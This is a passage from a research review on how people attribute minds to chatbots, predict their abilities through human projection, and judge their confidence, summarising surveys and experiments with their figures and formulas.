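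Some people probably do believe that chatbots have minds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* accepts that some attributions of a mind are likely harmless fun or roleplay, but suggests that a significant number of users may be sincere. It cites emerging data and several incidents in which people took extreme actions after becoming closely attached to a chatbot. The paper warns that such users may trust or invest in a system on false grounds and neglect the people around them.

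Questionnaires are still useful for comparing randomly assigned groups. Each group should contain a similar mix of people answering in shorthand, out of politeness or from sincere belief. A difference in average ratings therefore shows that the treatment changed something, though perhaps only what people were willing to say.

### From search engine to friend

Another approach is to ask people what they would compare AI to. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and give a reason, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted about nine-tenths of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 types. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Fewer people named a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%).

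The researchers scored how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as human-like. To score warmth and competence, software measured how close each answer was in meaning to words that people associate with those qualities. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the average competence score fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and fewer to a computer or search engine.

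This scoring is crude for any single answer. For example, it rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Such errors matter less in an average over a thousand people, but people can also use a human-like metaphor without believing that AI has a mind. The respondent who wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer" was talking about knowledge, and someone else might have compared it to a library for the same reason.

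Ratings of chatbots' minds fell as friendly metaphors spread. In July 2023, 33% of respondents gave ChatGPT the lowest possible score for consciousness, and a year later 43% did. Chen and colleagues surveyed a second group in August 2025 and found that, on the ten capacities they repeated, cognitive ratings had slipped from 5.6 to 5.2 while emotional ratings had hardly changed. Different samples may explain some of this, as Colombatto and colleagues suspect for their own figures. Even so, the surveys give no sign that belief in chatbot minds was growing. More people were using conversational assistants in those months, and that alone could make "assistant" a more natural comparison than "computer".

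The metaphors help predict trust. Demographics and use accounted for 12% of the variation in how much Cheng and colleagues' respondents trusted AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised that to 21%. Warmth and competence each predicted trust about as strongly as frequent use did, while human-likeness was a weaker predictor. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it much less. Everyone answered only once, so it is unclear from the survey whether the metaphors led to the trust or the reverse. The questions were also about AI in general, not chatbots.

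### Advice from a mind

Colombatto and colleagues' experiment also measured trust by whether participants took ChatGPT's advice. Participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw a choice labeled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The researchers took these choices from earlier participants so they could control the advice. The choices were right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. The advice contradicted people's first answers in 39% of cases. They switched in 58% of those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve.

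People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who rated it as more capable of feeling took it somewhat less often. The researchers suggest that users see memory and knowledge as signs of reliability, but suspect that an emotional AI would be volatile or biased.

Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more inclined to follow its advice. The results were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one. However, these participants did report more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match). A survey alone would therefore have suggested, misleadingly, that believing a chatbot is conscious leads people to rely on it.

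Participants who often used companion apps such as Replika credited ChatGPT with more consciousness and took less of its advice. Frequent use of ordinary chatbots predicted neither. Believing that a chatbot has feelings may well matter more when the question is about a relationship or a person's mental health, which a quiz about populations can't test.

### Machine, tool or companion

The advice experiment doesn't show that attributing a mind to a chatbot makes people rely on it, because the people who thought ChatGPT intelligent may have differed from the rest in other ways. Chen and colleagues tried to change that attribution. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults with no specialist knowledge of AI or computer science to watch one of three videos, or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how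 language models learn from data.

The one part that differed presented language models as machines, explaining how they generate text; as tools, explaining which tasks they suit; or as companions with intentions of their own. The three versions follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a complicated thing by its physical workings, by what it is designed to do, and by the beliefs and goals one can ascribe to it.

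People who watched the companion video gave the 40 capacities an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher cognitive ratings (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ratings (2.15 against 1.62), but not higher physiological ratings. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what they had heard. The effect was modest, and even these viewers placed emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos didn't lower ratings compared with seeing no video. Watching any video made people more confident in their ratings, although on average those ratings were about the same as those of people who saw no video.

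Crediting models with more of a mind didn't increase trust. People who saw the companion video trusted a model's outputs less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77), with the machine-video and no-video groups in between. Compared with people who saw no video, those who saw the machine or tool video were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. With each question they saw a reply from "Theta", an invented system. The researchers had written the replies in advance, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least most of the text. Half of the replies were wrong, and half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, one reply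 contained the claim that it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that diving there was completely banned. The researchers counted people as relying on Theta when their final answer matched its answer.

The companion video again raised mind attribution, but it didn't change overall reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 76% of the time with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

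The machine video did have one narrower effect. Participants overall agreed with consistent replies 85% of the time and with self-contradictory ones 62% of the time. Among those who had watched the video, the drop was larger, from 87% to 57%. Someone who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it half the time, so these viewers came close to disregarding the contradictory replies. They still accepted consistent replies as readily as other participants did. This caution is useful, but it helps only with faults that a reader can see in the text.

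The null result for companion viewers fits the advice experiment well. Their video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. If seeing a chatbot as more intelligent makes people rely on it more, and seeing it as more capable of feeling makes them rely on it less, the two effects could have cancelled out. Neither experiment tested this directly, and there are simpler explanations. One short video may not be enough to change behaviour, and agreement is an imprecise measure because it includes people who would have chosen the same answer without Theta.

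Using a chatbot can also undo some of a message's effect. Companion viewers who had already worked through Theta's replies gave lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't (5.4 against 5.8), and tool viewers showed a similar drop. Emotional ratings stayed the same. Reading several contradictory answers is a good reason to think less of a system's reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether the system has feelings. Theta contradicted itself far more often than a real chatbot would, so ordinary use may not have the same effect.

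### An act or a fault

People also interpret a chatbot's failures differently depending on whether they picture a mind or a machine. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave replies that made no sense, then interviewed them. Experienced users saw a fault, as *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes, while novices saw the program acting on its own.

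The nonsense also abruptly changed how people saw ChatGPT. It had seemed soothing and polite, but now struck them as either an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. People who think of a chatbot as a speaker are more likely to look for a motive behind a strange reply than people who think of it as a machine, who can attribute the reply to a malfunction. The study had 20 participants and used an old model, so it is evidence of how people interpret nonsense but not of how often they encounter it.

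A chatbot that apologises like a person can also bring people back. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that apologies from ChatGPT predicted a student's return the following week better than any kind of completed task did. The paper's explanation is that people automatically apply social rules to computers, so they respond to a chatbot's apology as they would to a person's. But a chatbot usually apologises after a user complains, and the students who complained may already have meant to continue.

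### Is it a mistake to talk about chatbots as if they were people?

Many writers object to describing AI as if it had a mind. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, published by the campaign group EPIC, argue that words such as "learning", "thinking" and "deciding" are technically inaccurate, worsen the harms of generative AI and help large technology companies control the debate about regulating it. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that such language hides the limits of systems that work by probability and so oversells them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that person-like terms are increasingly common in work on language models. They think even experts use these terms automatically.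 Lin recommends describing a system by its function, naming the tasks it can perform reliably.

The case for talking about chatbots as if they were people begins with Dennett's third kind of explanation. A chatbot's weights and arithmetic are too complicated for anyone to predict its next reply from them, but ascribing beliefs and goals to it often works. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, build a stronger claim on this about the "character" a user talks to, as distinct from the model that produces its words. They argue that ascribing mental states to the character is essential for predicting the conversation efficiently and accurately, which on Dennett's view is enough for those mental states to be real. By contrast, nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to Wilson, the volleyball a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast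 Away*, to predict what the ball will do.

Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that a chatbot has a lasting character. Each reply is a separate piece of processing, and data centres in different cities may handle successive replies, connected only by the written record of the chat. He concludes that the companion who seems to be present throughout is an illusion. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, so it doesn't matter how many machines produce it. They leave open whether characters are conscious, and offer their case as plausible rather than proven because it depends on accepting Dennett's account of mental states.

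*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends everyday usage more cautiously. People constantly ascribe mental states to language models, and the paper treats this as evidence about what words like "believe" mean, though good theoretical reasons can outweigh it. Anyone who departs far from ordinary usage therefore owes an explanation. The argument is weaker for mental states that require more than the right behaviour, which may be why the paper applies it to only some attributions.

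The two camps are partly arguing about different predictions. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian, thinking "it knows I don't eat meat" lets her correctly predict that the chatbot will leave steak off the menu it plans for her. Thinking of the chatbot as a person is much less reliable for explaining how it arrived at its words. It led CNTI's interviewees to assume that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and it would lead anyone to accept Claude's textbook account of how it had added two numbers.

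## How do people guess what a chatbot will be good at?

Nobody can try every question on a chatbot, so users judge from a few answers how it will do on the rest. Computer scientists and economists have measured these guesses since 2023 and found that people rely heavily on what they know about other people. Someone who sees a colleague solve a differential equation can safely assume that she can also add, and may be tempted to assume the same of a chatbot.

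### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this guesswork a mathematical form. They write *b(x)* for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that a model will answer question *x* correctly. After seeing the model's answer to a different question *x′*, the person may hold a new belief, *b(x | x′)*, and the change is

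$$\Delta = b(x \mid x') - b(x)$$

When people see a chatbot answer some questions, they revise their beliefs about how well it will answer others. Researchers call the rule that produces the new belief the human generalization function. For example, a person who watches a chatbot answer college physics questions may become more confident about its elementary maths but not about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

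These beliefs matter because they affect which questions people ask. An ordinary test fixes its list of questions in advance. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by how often a user would choose to put it to the model:

$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x)\,t(x)$$

Here *t(x)* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h(x)* is the share of the user's questions that are *x*. That share depends on the user's beliefs. For instance, a user might ask only questions for which *b(x)* is above some threshold.

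On this measure, a model can score lower than another even if it does at least as well on every question. Suppose model A gets all arithmetic right and everything else wrong. Model B gets all arithmetic and multivariable calculus right, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who knows that A is only good for arithmetic uses it only for that, and gets only right answers. Another user sees B solve multivariable calculus problems and concludes that it can do any maths. If she asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, 67% of its answers are right. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of use gives the first model the lower score.

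The percentage alone doesn't show that B's user is worse off. With ten questions of each kind, she gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while A's user gets 10 right answers and has to answer the other 20 questions herself. B is the worse choice only if the wrong answers do more harm than the extra right answers do good.

### What one answer changes

Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had done on another question and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

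In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's beliefs unchanged. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs that were likely to change someone's mind, and used more of those in later rounds. The resulting dataset of 18,972 examples over-represents these pairs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a single answer changes people's minds in everyday use.

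The changes in people's beliefs follow a pattern. BERT could tell the pairs of questions that changed beliefs from those that didn't with a score of 0.81, where a coin toss would score 0.5. A simple formula that knew only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer (a 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). In one pair, a right answer to a basic colour question had little effect on beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was much more likely to change them.

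Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for people and graded eight models on how well people's beliefs would match their results. The score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. People earn credit for believing in a right answer and for doubting a wrong one, and α sets how much the doubt counts. Someone who cares α times as much about avoiding wrong answers as about getting right ones should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1+α). If α is 1, the threshold is 50%. If α is 99, it is 99%.

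At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and larger models generally did better. At 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best (0.392). This may be because people in the survey didn't know which model they were judging and had only its first answer to go on. A stronger model gets that answer right more often, so people expect another success and are unprepared when the model fails. Meta's Llama-2 70B, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a sum wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but failed at an almost identical one.

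The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted that a model could answer the questions it got wrong, and all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. On average, people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is one or two percentage points, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and a simulation of human beliefs, so it may be noise. The data better support the weaker conclusion that people couldn't foresee the failures of any of these models, and that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its failures easier to foresee.

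### Judging a chatbot like a pupil

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people guess wrong because they judge an AI much as a teacher judges a pupil. The teacher assumes that each pupil has an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, δ, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of standardised tests use similar models, known as item response theory, to estimate pupils' ability from their answers.

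In this "ability model" some results are more revealing than others. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 88% and 12%. After one problem, the teacher should revise her opinion as follows:

| What the pupil does | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 81% |
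| Solves an easy problem | 53% |
| Fails a hard problem | 36% |
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |

Solving an easy problem tells the teacher almost nothing, and failing one tells her a great deal. This is sound reasoning about pupils. It goes wrong with an AI if people use the wrong measure of difficulty, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. The difficulty that people perceive for the AI is a mixture of the difficulty for humans, δ^H, and the true difficulty for the AI, δ^A:

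$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

If λ is 1, people assume that whatever is hard for humans is equally hard for the AI. If λ is 0, they see the AI's own strengths and weaknesses correctly.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed problems whose difficulty for people did not predict how well the AI would do. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems, from fourth grade to high school, to people online and to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. They measured difficulty by the percentage of people who got a problem wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those that almost everyone solved to those that almost everyone missed.

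They then paid other participants for accurate predictions. One group of 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each problem, and another 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate didn't fall as that share rose. Participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

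The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths than most people (80% on average against 64%), and people expect difficulty to matter less to someone who is good at maths, rather than because people only half project. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was -0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

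Participants also drew conclusions from single results as the ability model predicts. They estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. A success raised their estimates more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The effect of difficulty was about half as large after failures as after successes. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this an error, since most users know very little about how an AI works and human performance is a natural starting point. Starting there may even let users learn faster than treating each task separately, if what is hard for people is a fair guide to what is hard for the AI.

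### One ability or several?

The ability model gives each agent a single level of ability, but people usually have strengths in some subjects and weaknesses in others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people allow for this when they judge an AI. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an "AI system". The AI partners were language models chosen to roughly match the human partners' accuracy in each topic.

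A third of the participants never saw real scores. On average, they rated an AI partner 3.0 points (out of 12) above themselves and a human partner 0.8 points above. The others saw their own and their partner's real scores after each set. They adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets, but not far enough. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

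To find out how people thought the topics were connected, Kelly and colleagues fitted two item response theory models to the estimates, one with a single ability for each partner and one with a separate ability for each topic. The second fitted better for both human and AI partners, so participants noticed that partners were better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after seeing scores that showed otherwise. When participants discovered that a weak AI partner was worse than they had thought, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, although their first estimates for maths and video games had already been too low.

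Kelly's participants saw a dozen results at a time from one partner, which is much stronger evidence than a single answer. That may be why this finding seems inconsistent with Vafa and colleagues' pilot, in which one answer rarely affected beliefs about an unrelated question.

Participants relied less on how well they thought they had done when predicting an AI partner's performance than when predicting a human's. Those who thought they had done badly on a set of questions also expected less of a human partner, as if the questions had been hard for everyone, but their expectations of an AI partner barely changed. People in 2023 seem to have thought of an AI as good at most things, which poorly describes a system that can solve a hard equation and then fail an easy sum.

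### All or nothing

Projection can also affect which tasks people hand over to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux modeled a firm that fully projects human difficulty onto AI and has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. The firm would never settle on using AI for only one kind. If it used AI only for the hard tasks and the AI did better than people, the firm would conclude that the AI must be better at the easy ones too. If the AI did worse, the firm would stop using it altogether and see no further results that could change its mind. A firm that used AI for everything would still judge it by a single level of ability, so it could keep giving the AI tasks that people do better.

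An experiment in August 2024 tested how people divide problems between humans and an AI. Humans solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best plan was therefore to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then made a final decision for ten problems of each colour.

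Half of the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

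These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample, with groups of 150 and 159, people were also less likely to give every problem to the black box, but they weren't more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants who misjudged which problems were easy for people, so they told the second sample which problems were grade-school and which were high-school level. The explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the first result. People also expected less of the AI from the start when it was presented as a black box. The effect remained after controlling for those expectations, but the two presentations differed in name, logo, grammar and animation, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

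The mistake also had a fairly small effect on the number of problems solved. The best plan would solve about 14.4 of the 20 final problems, while giving them all to the AI would solve 13.2 and not using the AI at all would solve only 10.1. Most participants in both groups chose the best plan, so few of them can have projected as completely as the firm in the theory.

### Strange mistakes

People apply human standards other than difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stored list and shows the staff-checked answer for the closest match, rather than writing its own. When the match is wrong, a parent receives good advice on a different subject.

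Some irrelevant answers look more sensible than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is useless but understandable. A discussion of baby food brands is just as useless and much stranger. One study collected pairs of real exchanges in which parents asked the same question and got replies that other parents rated equally unhelpful. The replies differed in how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way.

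In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three helpful replies from the chatbot Dewey and then two unhelpful ones, which were either understandable or strange. Their estimate of how often Dewey answers correctly dropped after the unhelpful replies, and the drop was 80% larger for those who saw the strange ones. At the end they could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. In the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, but those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people.

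The parents reacted to how strange a mistake was, which may have been reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange reply from Dewey is a poor guide to its overall quality, because Dewey measures similarity between texts differently from people and most of its answers are very useful. But the experiment didn't test whether strange mistakes are a sign of more frequent mistakes. If they were for some other chatbot, users would be right to be put off by them.

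### Questions with no right answer

People also hand over to chatbots choices that depend on taste, such as how much risk to take with their money. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 Americans faced nine problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, with small sums at stake. Participants made their own choices and then predicted the average choice that a chatbot running on GPT-4o would make for a human user.

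| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens that would make it worth waiting 60 days instead of 30 for 150 | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

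In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. For the bet, the prediction moved in the wrong direction. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection.

People also expected the AI to share their own tastes, which the researchers call self-projection. In the first problem in the table, someone who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The same thing happened with a sharing problem participants had never faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. Generous people expected a generous AI, but people's willingness to take risks barely predicted how generous they expected it to be. Those with more experience of AI projected about as much as the rest, and their predictions were no more accurate.

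A follow-up in September 2025 asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. They projected their own tastes onto other people about as much as the earlier participants had onto the AI, so this seems to be a general habit in guessing what others will do, which people also apply to an AI. Their average predictions were much more accurate than those for the AI, probably because other people are more like them.

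He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that this can lead people to delegate too much, and that improving the AI can leave them worse off. Suppose a user's loss is the square of how far a choice is from the one she would want. If she decides without studying the problem, her expected loss is 1. The AI's choices are always 6 units off, but she notices only a fifth of that, or 1.2, and expects a loss of 1.44, so she decides for herself. Developers then improve the AI so that it is only 4 units off. She now sees an error of 0.8 and expects a loss of 0.64, so she delegates. Her real loss is 16, compared with an expected loss of 1 if she had decided for herself.

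GPT-4o had to choose immediately, and a current model that reasons before answering may choose differently. He and colleagues expect people's tendency to project their own choices onto AI to last longer than the gap between GPT-4o's choices and the average person's. When people with different tastes predict the same AI's choice and each leans towards their own, most will be wrong whatever the AI chooses.

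### Are today's models still uneven?

All the chatbots in these experiments are now old. Kelly and colleagues used models from before 2023, Vafa and colleagues' strongest model was GPT-4, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5. The leading models can now reliably solve school maths problems, so the mismatch in the experiment that used such problems has probably disappeared. But mismatches remain elsewhere. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes leading models as "jagged", meaning that they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

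Dreyfuss and Raux's participants gave ChatGPT a 90% chance of solving the problems that people found easiest. This kind of projection misleads people most on tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. The clearest recent example is a vision test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which set models 85 problems such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. Anyone who expected the models to solve these problems because people can would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Models released since the test appeared in July 2026 may do better.

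The newest models are uneven in less obvious ways. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on record in mathematics (170) but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. These gaps are small, but there is a larger one between test scores and performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models were given tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

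Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains in economic terms why experience may not solve the problem. Gans treats possible questions as points along a line, where a model has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest ones. Its expected error is zero at those points and grows in the gaps between them. A user needs to know how reliable the model is on her particular question, but she usually sees only its general quality. Two questions that look almost the same to her can differ in how reliably the model answers them.

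*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the earlier work on people. The researchers showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. They decided in advance whether the tool would fail once, three times or five times, and whether it would fail on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Because they controlled the errors, the results don't depend on the age of any model. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

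More errors led to lower bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. If people judge AI by the ability model, errors on simple diagrams should have lowered bids more than errors on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more. After five errors on simple diagrams, participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid about nine cents less than others who had seen the same errors.

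The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one result, so they had to rely on some assumption about the rest. Those in the diagram experiment saw ten results and a summary of the tool's error rate, so they had less need to guess. Their average bid may also not show everything they learned, because a person who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, with little change in the average.

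Anthis and colleagues conclude that people may accept an AI whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's, as long as they can tell what these are. They compare it to a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people rely on it without hesitation. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) similarly argues that developers should aim for fewer failures and for failures that people can detect and understand. Participants learned the diagram tool's failures easily because the failures all fell at one end of a visible scale. If Mollick is right that the best models' remaining weaknesses are hard even to describe, users will find them much harder to learn than the diagram tool's.

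## Can people tell how sure a chatbot is, or whether it is right?

A chatbot's own probabilities would help users decide whether to believe its answers, because they carry some information about which answers are right, but users normally see only the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. They compared model confidence, the probability a model gives to its answer being right, with human confidence, a person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right after reading it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.

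### Reading the models and asking the people

The researchers recruited 301 adults in the United States and used three models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option questions that ranged from high-school to professional level. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. If the letters had probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 and other tokens had the rest, the model's confidence in A would be 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50. Trivia questions had no answer options, so the researchers showed GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the rescaled probability of "true".

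They also had each model explain its answer. Participants read 40 questions with these explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions they then picked an answer themselves.

The first 122 participants saw the explanations as the models wrote them. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, where guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59 for the same models. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

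People were also badly calibrated on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because they gave high ratings to answers that were often wrong. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident and GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident, but the models' calibration errors were much smaller than people's.

### Working out the two scores

Suppose a reader rates how likely each of 100 answers is to be right. She gives 60 answers a 90% chance, and 40 of them are right. She gives the other 40 answers a 60% chance, and 22 of them are right.

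To get the calibration error, researchers group answers by rating, find the gap between the average rating and the share of right answers in each group, and weight each gap by the size of its group:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average rating}_m\,\bigr|$$

In the first group 67% are right, so the gap is 0.233. In the second 55% are right, so the gap is 0.05. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16, so her ratings are off by 16 percentage points on average.

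The discrimination score comes from pairing every right answer with every wrong one and checking which has the higher rating. This reader has 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which makes 2,356 pairs.

| Rating of the right answer | Rating of the wrong answer | Number of pairs | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 40 × 18 = 720 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 40 × 20 = 800 | ½ |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 22 × 18 = 396 | ½ |
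| 0.6 | 0.9 | 22 × 20 = 440 | 0 |

The credits add up to 720 + 400 + 198 = 1,318, and 1,318 / 2,356 is 0.56, slightly better than guessing. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets out the rule of half credit for ties. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives no credit for ties, so applied literally it would give this reader 0.31, which wrongly suggests that her ratings are worse than guessing.

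She could fix her calibration without improving her discrimination. If she said 67% whenever she now says 90%, and 55% whenever she now says 60%, her calibration error would fall to almost zero. Her discrimination score would stay at 0.56 because her ratings would still be in the same order, so she would know no better which answers to check. A general warning to trust chatbots less could, at best, improve her calibration in the same way.

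### Longer answers and hedged answers

The other 179 participants saw rewritten explanations. The researchers told each model to mention that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and they used three lengths, which made nine versions. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine words.

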